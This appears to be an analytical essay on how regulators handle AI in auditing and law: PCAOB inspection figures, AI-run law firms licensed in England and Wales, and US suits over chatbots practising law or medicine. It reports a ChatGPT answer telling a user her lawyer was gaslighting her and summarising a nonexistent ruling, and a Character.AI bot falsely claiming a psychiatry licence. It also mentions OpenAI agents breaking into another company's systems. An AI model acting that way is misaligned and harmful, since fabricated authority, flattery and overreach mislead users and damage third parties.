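The PCAOB's most widely used statistic is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, which means inspectors believe the firm signed its opinion without obtaining "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for it. In its inspection report on Deloitte, the PCAOB (2026) cautions that such a finding does not necessarily mean the audited company's accounts are wrong. The auditor may have approved accurate accounts without doing enough work to know they were accurate.

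The rate is also a poor estimate of the share of all audits that are deficient. Inspectors choose most audits because they look risky and examine only parts of each one, according to Thomson Reuters' *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results*. Comparisons over time are more useful, as long as the selection method stays the same.

For the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), the rate rose from 12% in 2020 to 16% in 2021 and 26% in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year*. It then fell steeply. The figures below come from the PCAOB staff report summarised in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026), and cover American firms except where stated. In 2025, inspectors looked at parts of 780 audits by 143 firms.

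| Firms inspected | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All firms | 38% | 23% |
| Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| Six global network firms, including the Big Four | 26% | 13% |
| Firms outside the networks with more than 100 listed clients | 52% | 18% |
| Firms outside the networks with 100 or fewer | 53% | 32% |
| Non-US members of global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Non-US firms outside the networks | 76% | 58% |

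George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's general counsel's office, doubts that audits improved this much. In *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), he calculates that the earlier trend would have produced a Big Four rate of 14–17%, and puts the odds of it falling to 8% by chance at one in 14,000. EY's rate fell from 37% to 28% to 5% in three inspection cycles. A year earlier, the PCAOB had published a staff study to explain a smaller improvement, but it published none with the new reports in August 2026. It also dated the four firms' reports up to nine weeks apart, after dating all four on the same day in 2025. Kramer suspects that some firms persuaded the board or the SEC to remove findings that inspectors had proposed, but admits that he is speculating about a confidential process.

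His calculation rules out luck only if the two years' samples are comparable, and the rate could also have fallen because inspectors chose different kinds of audits. The table is some evidence against favouritism towards the Big Four, since smaller American firms, which have less political influence, improved by more percentage points. More general leniency would fit those figures, but inspectors still faulted 66% of the brokerage firm audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Firms have manipulated inspections before. In 2019 KPMG paid the SEC $50 million after its staff used leaked lists of audits due for inspection to improve the files beforehand.

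The board's position has weakened. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB and moved its work to the SEC, but the Senate removed the provision. According to Kramer, the SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members, cut its budget and required it to reduce its staff. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* counts 28 completed auditing cases in 2025 before the chair, Erica Williams, left in July, and five after. Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* that in August 2026 the board was planning to close its Office of the Investor Advocate.

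The PCAOB was still a separate body in November 2026, when it set up five enforcement units. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that one of them is called "super intelligence". That unit will presumably handle cases involving AI.

### Samples, whole ledgers and evidence

Auditors have traditionally tested samples because nobody could read every entry in a large company's ledger. If 50 of a ledger's million entries are fraudulent, a random sample of 60 has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them. The sample is still useful for finding common mistakes. If all 60 entries are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the million are wrong. Auditors also pick out entries that look suspicious, such as large ones made just before the year end.

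Software can examine all million entries. The FRC's *Thematic Review* (2025) describes machine-learning tools that analyse every journal entry or sale and flag unusual patterns or riskier transactions. Suppose such a tool flags the strangest 1% of entries, including 40 of the 50 frauds. This is far better than the sample, but the team now has 10,000 entries to investigate, of which one in 250 is fraudulent, and must choose among them or use another tool to do so. The other ten frauds are among the 990,000 entries the tool did not flag, and a small sample of those will almost certainly miss them. The firm could estimate how many frauds the tool misses by planting fake ones in a copy of the ledger, though real fraudsters may be more inventive than the people who design the test.

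Even an auditor who read the ledger perfectly would miss whatever the company never recorded. Much of what mattered at Enron was in partnerships that it left out of its accounts, and the important question was whether accounting rules allowed this. An invoice for goods that never existed can also match its ledger entry exactly. To catch either problem, the auditor needs evidence from outside the ledger or sound judgement about the rules.

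Auditing standards require sufficient and appropriate evidence. Evidence is sufficient if there is enough of it, given the risk of error and the quality of the evidence. It is appropriate if it is relevant to the point in question and comes from a reliable source. A tool that reads the whole ledger produces a great deal of evidence, but if the records are unreliable, reading more of them cannot make up for that.

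AI affects this test in two ways. When a model selects entries for people to examine, the auditor relies on it to rule out the rest, so the firm needs to know how often it misses something. When a model judges the evidence, for example by reading a contract and concluding that the company recorded a sale in the right year, the evidence is still the contract, not the model's conclusion, and someone has to be able to check the conclusion against it. A second model could do that check, but models trained on similar data may misread the same clause.

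Auditors most often fall short in areas that depend on judgement. FRC inspectors found problems in 49% of the 2025–26 inspections that covered impairment, which is the decision to write down an asset that has lost value. The most common fault was failing to challenge managers' assumptions. A tool that scans ledgers does little about this. A language model might do more, because it could compare a company's forecast with those of its competitors and list the weak assumptions. The auditor would still have to challenge the managers on those assumptions, even though their company pays the auditor's fee.

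### What firms know about their own tools

For its 2025 review, the FRC asked the UK's six largest audit firms how they approve automated tools for use in audits. All six tested whether a tool worked as intended before releasing it, but none formally measured how its tools affected audit quality. They mostly counted how many teams used a tool, typically for software licensing, and one firm reported use against targets. Only two stated a tool's limitations in their approval forms. The firms acknowledged that their approval processes might not cover the added risks of AI and were planning changes. The FRC urged them to make these changes as soon as possible because teams were already using AI tools.

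The firms had answered the FRC's questions in 2024, so some may have started measuring since. At the time, they used generative AI only for tools such as chatbots that helped staff. By July 2026, according to the FRC's annual review, some firms were using it to perform audit procedures and write the documentation. The FRC also expected AI agents, which carry out a series of tasks towards a goal, to appear in audits soon.

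The lack of measurement also makes the American figures harder to interpret. Better technology may have helped to cut the Big Four's deficiency rate to 8%, but the PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, said in the staff report that the board was still trying to identify what had produced the results.

Regulators have so far relied more on guidance than on new rules. The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), published alongside the review, sets out what an audit team must record when it uses an AI tool and what the firm can keep centrally. The FRC later added guidance on generative AI and agents. In the United States, the PCAOB's *All Oversight Updates* lists a July 2024 staff paper on generative AI, which drew on conversations with firms. A month earlier, the PCAOB had changed its rules, amending its standards on evidence to cover technology-assisted analysis. An auditor who uses software to pick out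 items for investigation must now follow up what those items reveal about errors or weak controls. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards the UK adapts, proposed a revised evidence standard in 2022 and later merged it into a wider project on how auditors respond to risk.

The FRC's latest guidance addresses the conflict of interest that arises because clients pay their auditors. A tool that reads a company's whole ledger may show that the company overpays some suppliers or collects its debts slowly, which managers would like to know. In November 2026, the FRC warned that sharing such findings can endanger an auditor's independence, especially if producing them was not part of the audit (Umesh, 2026, *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*). The guidance also covers auditors who let the client use the tool directly. *UK regulator warns audit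 firms over independence risks of hyping AI insights* (Hodge, 2026) described the guidance as a warning against overselling AI to win additional work. Consulting gave Andersen a reason to keep Enron happy, and AI could let firms sell something similar as a by-product of the audit.

### Cheating in professional examinations

Accountancy bodies still control much of the licensing, and AI has made their examinations harder to protect from cheating. The Association of Chartered Certified Accountants (ACCA), which is based in London and has more than half a million students worldwide, began letting candidates sit examinations at home during the Covid pandemic. In December 2025 it announced that from March 2026 candidates would have to sit them in person unless they had exceptional reasons. Its chief executive, Helen Brand, said that methods of cheating were developing faster than the safeguards.

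Supervising exams in person fairly reliably ensures that candidates work unaided, though the burden falls mainly on students who live far from a test centre. These exams do not measure how well candidates will later work with AI. Candidates who know the standards without help may be better at noticing an AI tool's mistakes, but ACCA would need to test that skill directly to be confident of it.

Accountants cheated on professional tests before chatbots existed. In 2022 EY paid the SEC $100 million because American staff had cheated on tests, including ethics exams that some of them needed for their licences, and because the firm had withheld evidence of the cheating from investigators. In 2024 the PCAOB fined KPMG's Dutch firm $25 million over widespread answer-sharing in internal training tests. Outside regulators imposed both penalties. ACCA's decision is a more favourable case for self-regulation,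 since a professional body acted against the convenience of its own students. But the decision also served its members, because a credential that anyone could obtain with a chatbot would have been worth little to them.

### Whether outside regulators cope better

The evidence somewhat favors outside regulation. No large firm ever failed a peer review, whereas PCAOB inspectors found serious deficiencies in about a quarter of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023. These results aren't directly comparable, because peer reviewers judged a firm's whole system and inspectors judge single audits. Still, the inspectors published findings that displeased the powerful firms they inspected. The FRC was likewise able to question six competitors and publish a weakness they shared. The AICPA issued guidance on AI for auditors in October 2026 (Umesh, 2026, *AICPA issues AI guidance for financial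 statement auditors*), more than a year after the FRC's first guidance and two years after the PCAOB staff paper.

Regulators have less of an advantage in understanding the technology. The FRC (2025) developed its first AI guidance with a working group that drew on technical experts from across the profession. It had little choice, because the firms build most of the tools and hold the data on how they perform. The review took more than a year from the first questions to publication, and its observations were not binding. Freidson's first claim for the professions, that outsiders cannot evaluate the work, is therefore partly true even when the outsiders have legal powers and expert staff.

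Regulators in both countries are also moving towards greater use of firms' own quality controls. The FRC now puts more emphasis on them and inspects individual audits more selectively, though it denies reducing its effort. Logothetis wants inspectors to use firms' internal assessments to find risky clients, which could mean inspecting more audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reported that in June 2026 the PCAOB proposed dropping a 2024 rule that would have made the largest auditors employ an outside expert to evaluate those controls. This approach can work where firms measure the right things, but in 2024 the controls at Britain's largest firms included no formal measure of whether automated tools made audits better or worse.

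Outside regulators could obtain that measure, because they already inspect hundreds of audits a year. They could record which AI tools each team used and compare the deficiencies in audits done with and without them. A simple comparison would probably make the tools look better than they are, since some firms told the FRC that they try new ones on lower-risk audits first. A fairer test would have a team without the tools repeat some of the AI-assisted work and record what each approach missed. Firms have little reason to pay for this, particularly if they might have to show the results to an inspector, so a regulator would have to require it.

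## AI law firms licensed in England and Wales

Solicitors, who advise clients and prepare most court cases in England and Wales, lost control of their own regulation in the same decade as American auditors. This happened because of years of complaints about cost and service rather than one major scandal. Their current regulator has licensed law firms in which software does most of the work and solicitors are accountable for it.

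### How solicitors lost control

For most of the twentieth century, solicitors had a near monopoly on conveyancing, the legal work of transferring a house from seller to buyer. Much of it was routine, and many firms depended on the income. In 1983 a Labour MP, Austin Mitchell, introduced a bill to end the monopoly, and the government then promised its own reform. The Administration of Justice Act 1985 created a rival occupation, the licensed conveyancer, with its own regulator, the Council for Licensed Conveyancers. Solicitors began cutting their fees before the first conveyancers opened for business in 1987.

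In 2003 the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body, still both represented its members and dealt with complaints about them. That year the government asked Sir David Clementi, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, to review the arrangement. His report of December 2004 recommended separating the two jobs, creating a board to oversee all the legal regulators, and letting non-lawyers invest in law firms. His case grew stronger in 2006, when a government-appointed commissioner fined the Law Society £250,000 for an inadequate plan for handling complaints.

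The Legal Services Act 2007 put most of Clementi's proposals into law. It reserves only six activities for authorised people and firms: appearing in court, conducting litigation, preparing certain property documents, probate, notarial work and administering oaths. Ordinary legal advice is not reserved, so anyone may sell it, although a 1999 law restricts immigration advice to qualified or registered advisers. The Law Society handed regulation to the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), whose board has a majority of non-lawyers, and the new Legal Services Board supervises the SRA. The Act also allowed "alternative business structures", which are law firms that non-lawyers wholly or partly own or manage.

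In England and Wales, a software company can draft letters and explain the law without a licence unless it takes on reserved work. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) can then authorise the company itself as a law firm. The SRA was able to license an AI-based firm under existing law once it had evidence that the firm could follow the rules.

### Garfield.Law

In May 2025 the SRA authorised Garfield.Law, which helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. Its founders are Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, and it has outside investors. Before the 2007 Act, neither Long nor the outside investors could have owned a share of a solicitors' firm.

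Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes how Garfield, the firm's AI system, works. A client uploads an unpaid invoice and any contract. The software checks whether the legal deadline for suing has passed, advises whether the client has a claim, and checks the companies register to see if the debtor is solvent. It then offers to send a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. The formal letter tells the debtor that Garfield is an AI system. If the debtor replies, the software asks the client about the reasons given and drafts a response. It can also issue a claim, request judgment if the debtor does not respond, answer a defence, and prepare the documents and written argument for a trial.

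Anyone may write a reminder letter for somebody else, but Garfield needs its licence from the moment it issues a claim for a client, because issuing a claim is conducting litigation.

The SRA's two main limits are that Garfield cannot propose case law, which removes the best-known source of invented citations, and cannot take any step without the client's approval. According to Legal Era's *SRA authorises first law firm providing legal services*, Garfield also said on its website that it would not advise on the merits of a case, though telling clients whether they have a claim comes close to doing so. The client's approval is a weak check on legal mistakes. For example, a plumber can confirm that a customer owes £900, but probably cannot tell whether the software calculated the deadline correctly.

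Checking the law is therefore up to the firm. Young told Legal Futures that during the launch he was reading every document the system generated for live claims. Once he was confident in them, he planned to move to "risk-based sampling", which means checking a selection weighted towards the cases most likely to go wrong. The SRA spent eight months examining the product, the people and the risks before authorising the firm, and said it would continue to monitor the firm.

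Specific solicitors are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, although the SRA's announcement did not name them. The firm must also carry the professional insurance that every SRA-regulated firm needs. For a limited company, the minimum cover has long been £3 million for each claim. That easily covers one lost debt of £10,000, but a software fault could affect many clients at once. Standard policy terms let an insurer treat all losses from a single act or omission as one claim. If a faulty update ruined 600 cases worth £10,000 each, the clients would lose £6 million, and the insurer might argue that it owed only £3 million.

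Garfield has started more than 600 claims and says it recovered or resolved over £500,000 in just over a year, according to Slaughter and May's *First court case win for AI powered law firm*. These figures measure activity, not how often the system makes mistakes. In June 2026 the firm announced its first trial victory. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, had used Garfield to pursue £7,000 in unpaid fees at Wandsworth County Court. The software prepared the claim, a response to the defence and counterclaim, and four witness statements. A human barrister, Dominic Li, then argued the case, which depended on what the two sides had agreed orally.

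Robbie (2026), in *AI law firm wins court case in legal profession first*, reported that no lawyer had overseen the work before trial. If that is right, solicitors in a disputed case were accountable for witness statements that none of them had checked. One win in an unreported judgment is also weak evidence of quality, since a claimant with a good case can win despite mediocre preparation.

### LawFairy and the firms that followed

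LawFairy, which the SRA authorised in February 2026, uses generative AI only to support its interface, not to reach legal conclusions, and so avoids many of the problems of language models. Its founder, Raj Panasar, a former corporate lawyer who learned to code, turned immigration rules into a fixed series of decisions, so the same facts always lead to the same result and a reader can trace each step. Thomas (2026), in *Future of law*, described the firm as working entirely through AI, but Panasar prefers not to call its rules AI.

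LawFairy charges £149 for a report on which visa or nationality route fits a client's circumstances. It refers anyone who wants further advice to another law firm. Panasar said that immigration lawyers had helped to test the system thousands of times, and Legal Futures' *Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA* reported that the system therefore needs no ongoing supervision.

Fixed rules prevent random mistakes, but if Panasar misreads a new regulation, every client the regulation covers will get the same wrong answer. Clients can also misdescribe their circumstances, and many immigration decisions depend on an official's judgement of the evidence. Lawyers can check the system more efficiently than Garfield's, because correcting a rule once corrects it for every client, but someone must first notice the error.

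LawFairy's first completed consumer case was encouraging. Rose (2026), in *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm*, reported that a Swiss man came to the firm after discovering that his adviser had prepared his application under the wrong visa category. The software identified the right one. A solicitor at another firm then found further problems and handled the corrected application, which was approved in September. Both the software and the solicitor contributed, so the case is better evidence for dividing the work between them than for automating all of it.

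Another firm, Conclusive Legal, opened in November 2026, offering fixed-price litigation and calling itself "human first" (Legal Futures, *AI-native litigation firm goes live after SRA approval*, 2026). Hilborne (2026) reported in *European AI-first law firm aims to become English ABS* that a European firm whose AI agents do most of the preparation plans to apply for a licence in 2027.

Keith, a conveyancing firm that aims to automate 80% of the work of a house sale, deliberately chose the Council for Licensed Conveyancers over the SRA as its regulator, according to The Legal AI Index's *Keith*. Parliament created the Council to bring in competition from human conveyancers, and the Council is now licensing software-based competition too. Having two regulators gives a sound idea a second chance if one is too cautious, but it could also let a weak firm look for the easier licence.

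### Mazur and work done under supervision

While these firms were starting up, the courts were deciding a case about how much litigation a solicitor may delegate. It began when the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys used another firm, Goldsmith Bowers, to sue Julia Mazur and Jerome Stuart for unpaid fees. Peter Middleton, who worked at Goldsmith Bowers but had no practising certificate, signed the document setting out the claim. According to Taylor Wessing's *Who can do what in litigation* (2026), this prompted a challenge alleging that he was conducting litigation unlawfully.

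In September 2025 the High Court ruled that an unauthorised person could help a solicitor conduct litigation but could not conduct it, even under supervision. Many firms rely on experienced non-solicitors to run cases day to day. Foot Anstey's *The Mazur judgment* describes the alarm that this routine delegation might be a crime. The Chartered Institute of Legal Executives, many of whose members do this work, appealed.

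The Court of Appeal reversed the ruling on 31 March 2026. An unauthorised person may carry out any task involved in conducting litigation, so long as they act for an authorised individual who remains responsible for the task. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court of Appeal confirms unauthorised individuals can lawfully perform tasks* explains that the law then treats the authorised individual as the person conducting the litigation. That individual must properly direct, manage, supervise and control the work. The judges left regulators to decide what this means in practice, and Bristol Law Society's *Mazur* warns that inadequate supervision can still be a criminal offence.

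The reasoning helps AI firms, although the case concerned people. If a solicitor may delegate issuing a claim to an unqualified employee, it is hard to see why the solicitor could not delegate it to software under the same control. If the High Court's ruling had stood, Garfield might have had to argue that software that issues a claim is only helping a solicitor to issue it.

The condition about control is harder for these firms to meet. Akber Datoo, a member of the Law Society's council, points out that the 2007 Act does not define when an AI system stops being a lawyer's tool and starts to carry out part of the litigation itself. He imagines a system that chooses the next step, writes the claim and triggers its filing while a solicitor only nominally reviews its work. It is doubtful that such a solicitor is conducting the litigation. The firm could reply that it holds its own authorisation,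 but this may not be enough, because the appeal decision depended on control by an authorised individual.

The SRA published new guidance on supervision in June 2026. The guidance is 24 pages long, up from nine, according to Legal Futures' *SRA rewrites supervision guidance after Mazur ruling*, and the New Law Journal reported that it also covers AI. Firms must match their supervision to the risk, and RPC's *Lawyers Covered* (2026) notes that having a supervision structure on paper is not enough. Taddia's *SRA Tells Firms To Match Oversight To Risk After Mazur* (2026) reports that in some cases a supervisor may need to be aware of every file.

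This limits how far a firm like Garfield can rely on sampling. A claim for an undisputed invoice may need little individual attention, but Taquidir's case, which involved a counterclaim and a dispute over an oral contract, probably needed a solicitor who knew the file.

### The Law Society's worries

The Law Society welcomed Garfield's authorisation as a milestone, but its chief executive, Ian Jeffery, said that safeguards were essential and that solicitors remained accountable, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025). The Law Society repeated the point about accountability in October 2026, according to Law360's *Lawyers Can't Shift Blame For AI Errors, Law Society Warns*. Datoo compares solicitors in this position to a fuse, which burns out when something fails but does not direct the current. He worries that solicitors who lack the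 time or knowledge to challenge a system would take the blame for decisions they did not really make.

Paul Philip, the SRA's chief executive when it approved Garfield, responded to the general worry about safety by pointing to the people who go without legal help. He said the profession should not "pull up the drawbridge" on innovations that might make it cheaper. The SRA has since been stricter about responsibility. Its warning notice *Misuse of AI* (2026), issued in August, states that AI has no legal personality, so solicitors and firms remain accountable for their work however they prepared it. The notice followed 42 reports of possible AI misuse across the profession in the year from July 2025, according to the New Law Journal.

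The notice establishes who is to blame, but Datoo asked whether that person had any control. He wanted the SRA to give examples of how closely solicitors should review AI-generated work and what records they should keep. The June guidance, published after he wrote, partly meets his request by including case studies on supervision.

### What is left of the three roles

Licensing, standard-setting and discipline all survive in the regulation of AI-based law firms, but solicitors no longer control most of them.

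| Role | Before the 2007 Act | For an SRA-regulated AI firm now |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | The Law Society licensed individual solicitors | The SRA licenses the firm and its solicitors |
| Standard-setting | The Law Society wrote the rules of conduct | The SRA writes separate codes for firms and individuals, and the courts interpret the Act |
| Discipline | The Law Society investigated, and a tribunal could strike solicitors off | The SRA investigates and can fine firms or individuals, and the tribunal can still strike solicitors off |

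Solicitors keep the most influence over discipline, because they outnumber lay members on the tribunal's panels. The Law Society can still publish its own interpretation of the rules, as it did after the Mazur appeal, but firms have to follow the SRA's.

Entity regulation suits AI firms because a firm controls its software and can change it for every client at once. But it depends heavily on one regulator, the SRA, whose record is mixed. In 2024 an independent review for the Legal Services Board found that the SRA had not acted adequately before the collapse of Axiom Ince, a law firm from which more than £60 million of clients' money had gone missing. *SRA sets out plan for "comprehensive regulatory supervision function"* (Rose, 2026) reports that the SRA now proposes to supervise risks at the level of firms and markets as well as individuals. A fast-growing AI firm would test the SRA's ability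 to supervise in this way.

### What a named solicitor is worth

Suppose an AI firm issues 1,000 claims a month, 20 of which contain a serious mistake, and a solicitor checks 50 at random. The solicitor will find at least one of the faulty claims in nearly two months out of three, but on average 19 of the 20 will go out unchecked. Weighting the sample towards difficult cases should catch more, provided the solicitor can predict where the software goes wrong.

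The solicitor's accountability still has some value for the clients in those 19 cases, because they have a regulated firm to complain to and an insurer that may pay, whether or not anybody read their documents. The solicitor could also lose their career, so they have a reason to test every update and to stop the system when a sample looks bad. Discipline is fairer here than it would be for the experts in the study who had to present AI decisions they could not overrule, but only if the solicitor can actually stop the system.

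People on the other side of a claim get less protection. A debtor who does not notice a mistaken claim may end up with a court judgment that damages their credit record, and the firm's insurance mainly compensates its own clients. Young argues that Garfield is good for defendants because it presents claims properly. That is plausible if the claim would otherwise be badly drafted by someone without a lawyer, but less reassuring if low prices lead to many more claims.

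A solicitor who checks only a sample of claims is working more like a factory quality controller than a lawyer as the Act's drafters knew the role. That can work, but the public needs to know how large the sample is and what the checks reveal. The SRA could make publishing both a condition of the licence. Since Garfield reportedly handles only about a dozen new claims a week, the SRA could also ask for a solicitor to check every claim until the error rate has been measured, and only then let the firm check fewer.

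## Lawsuits and bans against unlicensed chatbots in the United States

In England and Wales anyone may sell ordinary legal advice, and a regulator could license AI firms that wanted to do more. American states, by contrast, generally reserve legal advice to lawyers, and most have no licence that a software company could apply for. The traditional response to an outsider who gives such advice is a charge of unauthorised practice, which can lead to an injunction, a fine or, in some states, a criminal conviction. Lawyers won a case of this kind against software long before ChatGPT, but the win was undone about five months later.

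### Quicken Family Lawyer

In the late 1990s Parsons Technology sold Quicken Family Lawyer, a program with more than 100 legal forms, including wills, leases and premarital agreements. It asked the user questions and added or removed clauses based on the answers. The Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee, which the Texas Supreme Court appoints, sued to stop the program's sale. Parsons replied that it was a publisher and had no personal contact with its customers.

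In January 1999 a federal judge, Barefoot Sanders, ruled in *Unauthorized Practice of Law Committee v. Parsons Technology* that selling Parsons's legal-forms program was practising law, and banned it in Texas. Unlike a printed book of forms, the program did part of the work of choosing and adapting a form for the user. Sanders called it a "cyber-lawyer". He also rejected Parsons's argument that the ban violated its freedom of speech.

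The Texas legislature quickly amended the law so that selling legal software or similar products is not the practice of law if the products clearly state that they are no substitute for a lawyer's advice. A federal appeals court then lifted the ban in June 1999. The committee had proved its case under the old law, but legislators had decided that people should be able to buy the product. As Larson's account of professions would predict, the lawyers' market shelter lasted only as long as the state was willing to guarantee it.

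### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The best-known case about a chatbot began with an insurance dispute. Graciela Dela Torre, who worked for Nippon Express USA, had disability insurance from Nippon Life Insurance Company of America. The insurer stopped her payments in 2021, and she sued. They settled in January 2024. She gave up all claims connected with the policy in return for a payment, and the court permanently dismissed the case.

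A year later Dela Torre asked her lawyer to reopen her case, and he explained why that was impossible. According to the complaint that Nippon Life (2026) later filed against OpenAI, she pasted his reply into ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT answered that he was. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to draft a motion to reopen the case, which argued among other things that the lawyers had pressed her into signing a blank signature page. The judge denied the motion in February 2025, finding that she had simply changed her mind.

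By Nippon's count, she followed that motion with 21 others, a subpoena and eight notices and statements. She also sued two other companies and added Nippon to that lawsuit in March 2025. By the time Nippon sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions and similar requests in that case, plus 14 requests for the court to accept facts without proof. One document cited a federal ruling that does not exist. ChatGPT summarized the ruling when Nippon asked about it.

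Nippon sued OpenAI in federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. It claims that OpenAI practised law without a licence, induced Dela Torre to break the settlement and helped her abuse the courts. It wants $300,000 for its legal costs, $10 million in punitive damages and an order stopping OpenAI from practising law in Illinois. An OpenAI spokesperson said the complaint "lacks any merit whatsoever", according to ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*.

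In May, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case. According to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*, the company argued that ChatGPT does not practise law, because it is a tool rather than a person and has no legal knowledge to apply. OpenAI also said that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use a tool to do so, and that the judge in her own cases could deal with any bad arguments. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026, when *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) described the arguments on both sides.

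Kalish accuses OpenAI of inconsistency for praising ChatGPT's help to people without lawyers while denying that it can give legal advice. These positions are more compatible than they sound, since a book of legal forms helps people without giving legal advice. But ChatGPT, unlike a book, can read a letter from someone's lawyer, tell her that he is manipulating her and then draft her motion. Kalish thinks a friend without a licence who had done the same would clearly have broken the law. Judge Sanders objected to a program that merely adjusted clauses, so he would presumably have objected to this too.

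Nippon is suing OpenAI under a nineteenth-century Illinois law that forbids any unlicensed "person" to practise as a lawyer. Whether ChatGPT is a person matters less than OpenAI suggests, because the defendant is the company. But Nippon may have chosen the wrong statute. Illinois also has a 1917 law against corporations providing legal services, which Nippon did not use and Kalish considers the obvious fit.

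Eran Kahana, a lawyer who specialises in AI, thinks that ChatGPT did give Dela Torre legal advice. But in Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, he argues that whether this was unauthorised practice is the wrong question, and that Nippon's other two claims may survive even if that one fails. He reasons that they only require OpenAI's system to have foreseeably produced meritless filings that harmed someone else. That seems too optimistic. By its own summary of Illinois law, Nippon has to prove that OpenAI knew about the settlement and intentionally induced Dela Torre to break it. Nippon says that she told ChatGPT about the settlement and that OpenAI monitors conversations. But automated monitoring of a vast number of chats doesn't show that anybody at OpenAI knew about this settlement.

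Nippon has also cited OpenAI's report on a separate incident, in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into another company's systems. OpenAI wrote that the agents were "hyperfocused" on their goal, which Nippon considers inconsistent with calling ChatGPT only a predictor of words. The report helps Nippon argue that an AI system can pursue a goal, but not that OpenAI wanted Dela Torre to sue.

Laws against unauthorised practice are mainly meant to protect clients from incompetent advisers. Here the client has not complained, and the plaintiff, Nippon, is her opponent. Nippon's losses may be real, but courts can prevent such losses more directly by penalising the person who files the documents. Pierga (2026), in *GPT, Esquire*, mentions a Missouri appeals court that ordered a man representing himself to pay $10,000 for a frivolous appeal citing invented cases. Such penalties do little to deter people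 who don't realise that the citations are false, and they cost OpenAI nothing.

The order that Nippon wants would affect many more people than Dela Torre. Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of court documents from people without lawyers. People without lawyers brought half of all new cases in the federal appeals courts in 2025, according to Pierga. Some have weak claims and would be better off without encouragement to pursue them. Others have good claims but cannot afford a lawyer, and without ChatGPT they may have no help at all.

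### Pennsylvania's suit against Character.AI

Pennsylvania has a simpler case because it alleges that a chatbot falsely claimed to have a licence. Character.AI is a website and app on which users have created more than 18 million characters for other people to talk to. In spring 2026, an investigator from the state's licensing agency searched it for "psychiatry" and chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient."

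The investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered an assessment. When he asked whether it could judge if medication might help, the chatbot replied that this was within its remit as a doctor. It also said it was licensed in Pennsylvania and gave a false licence number. Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by 17 April, according to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

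The department and its State Board of Medicine sued Character.AI's owner, Character Technologies, on 1 May. They asked a state court to order the company to stop its chatbots "from engaging in the unlawful practice of medicine and surgery" (Associated Press, *Shapiro admin alleges company's AI chatbots illegally pose as doctors*, 2026). To win damages, Nippon must show that OpenAI caused its losses. Pennsylvania law does not require the board to show that anyone was injured, so it can act before a patient follows bad advice.

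Spotlight PA (2026), a non-profit news organisation, found the same problem on five sites besides Character.AI: Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI. On each site, a chatbot claimed to be a licensed doctor and gave a false Pennsylvania licence number when prompted. The test shows how easily a reporter could get such a claim, but it did not measure how often patients encounter one. Still, a licence number is simple to check against a public register, and a company could block its chatbots from giving one at all.

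Character.AI's best defence is that its characters are fictional. A television drama can include a doctor with an invented licence number, and the company displays notices that its characters are not real people. But viewers cannot describe their symptoms to a television doctor and get an answer. When the investigator asked whether Emilie held a licence in his state, the chatbot's reply contradicted a notice elsewhere on the screen, and a depressed user might well believe the chatbot.

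### Claiming a licence, doing the work and giving bad advice

Pennsylvania's evidence is mostly about a false claim, but its statute mostly covers practising medicine, so the court may have to decide whether talking to someone about depression counts as medicine. A rule against making such false claims would avoid that question. States now have several ways of dealing with chatbots, and these place quite different demands on companies.

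| Rule | Example | What a company has to do | What the rule misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on claiming a licence | California's AB 489 | Stop its chatbot from implying that a licensed person is giving the advice | Bad advice from a chatbot that admits to being software |
| Ban on doing the work | Illinois's AI therapy law | Stop offering the service, or have a licensed professional provide it | Therapy-like conversations with general chatbots |
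| Liability for advice | Lawsuits over ChatGPT's medical advice | Pay damages if a court holds it responsible for an injury | Harm that nobody notices or can afford to sue over |

California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, extends the state's ban on impersonating health professionals to AI. Companies may not use wording in their advertising or chatbot responses that implies a licensed human is providing the care or advice, and each use counts as a separate violation. The relevant licensing board can enforce the law and ask a court for an injunction, so the medical board would handle a chatbot posing as a doctor. New York legislators have considered a wider bill against chatbots posing as licensed professionals, which would also let users sue, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

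A ban on claiming a licence is easy to obey and hard to object to. It also lets a company offer almost any service, as long as the company is honest about the source of the advice.

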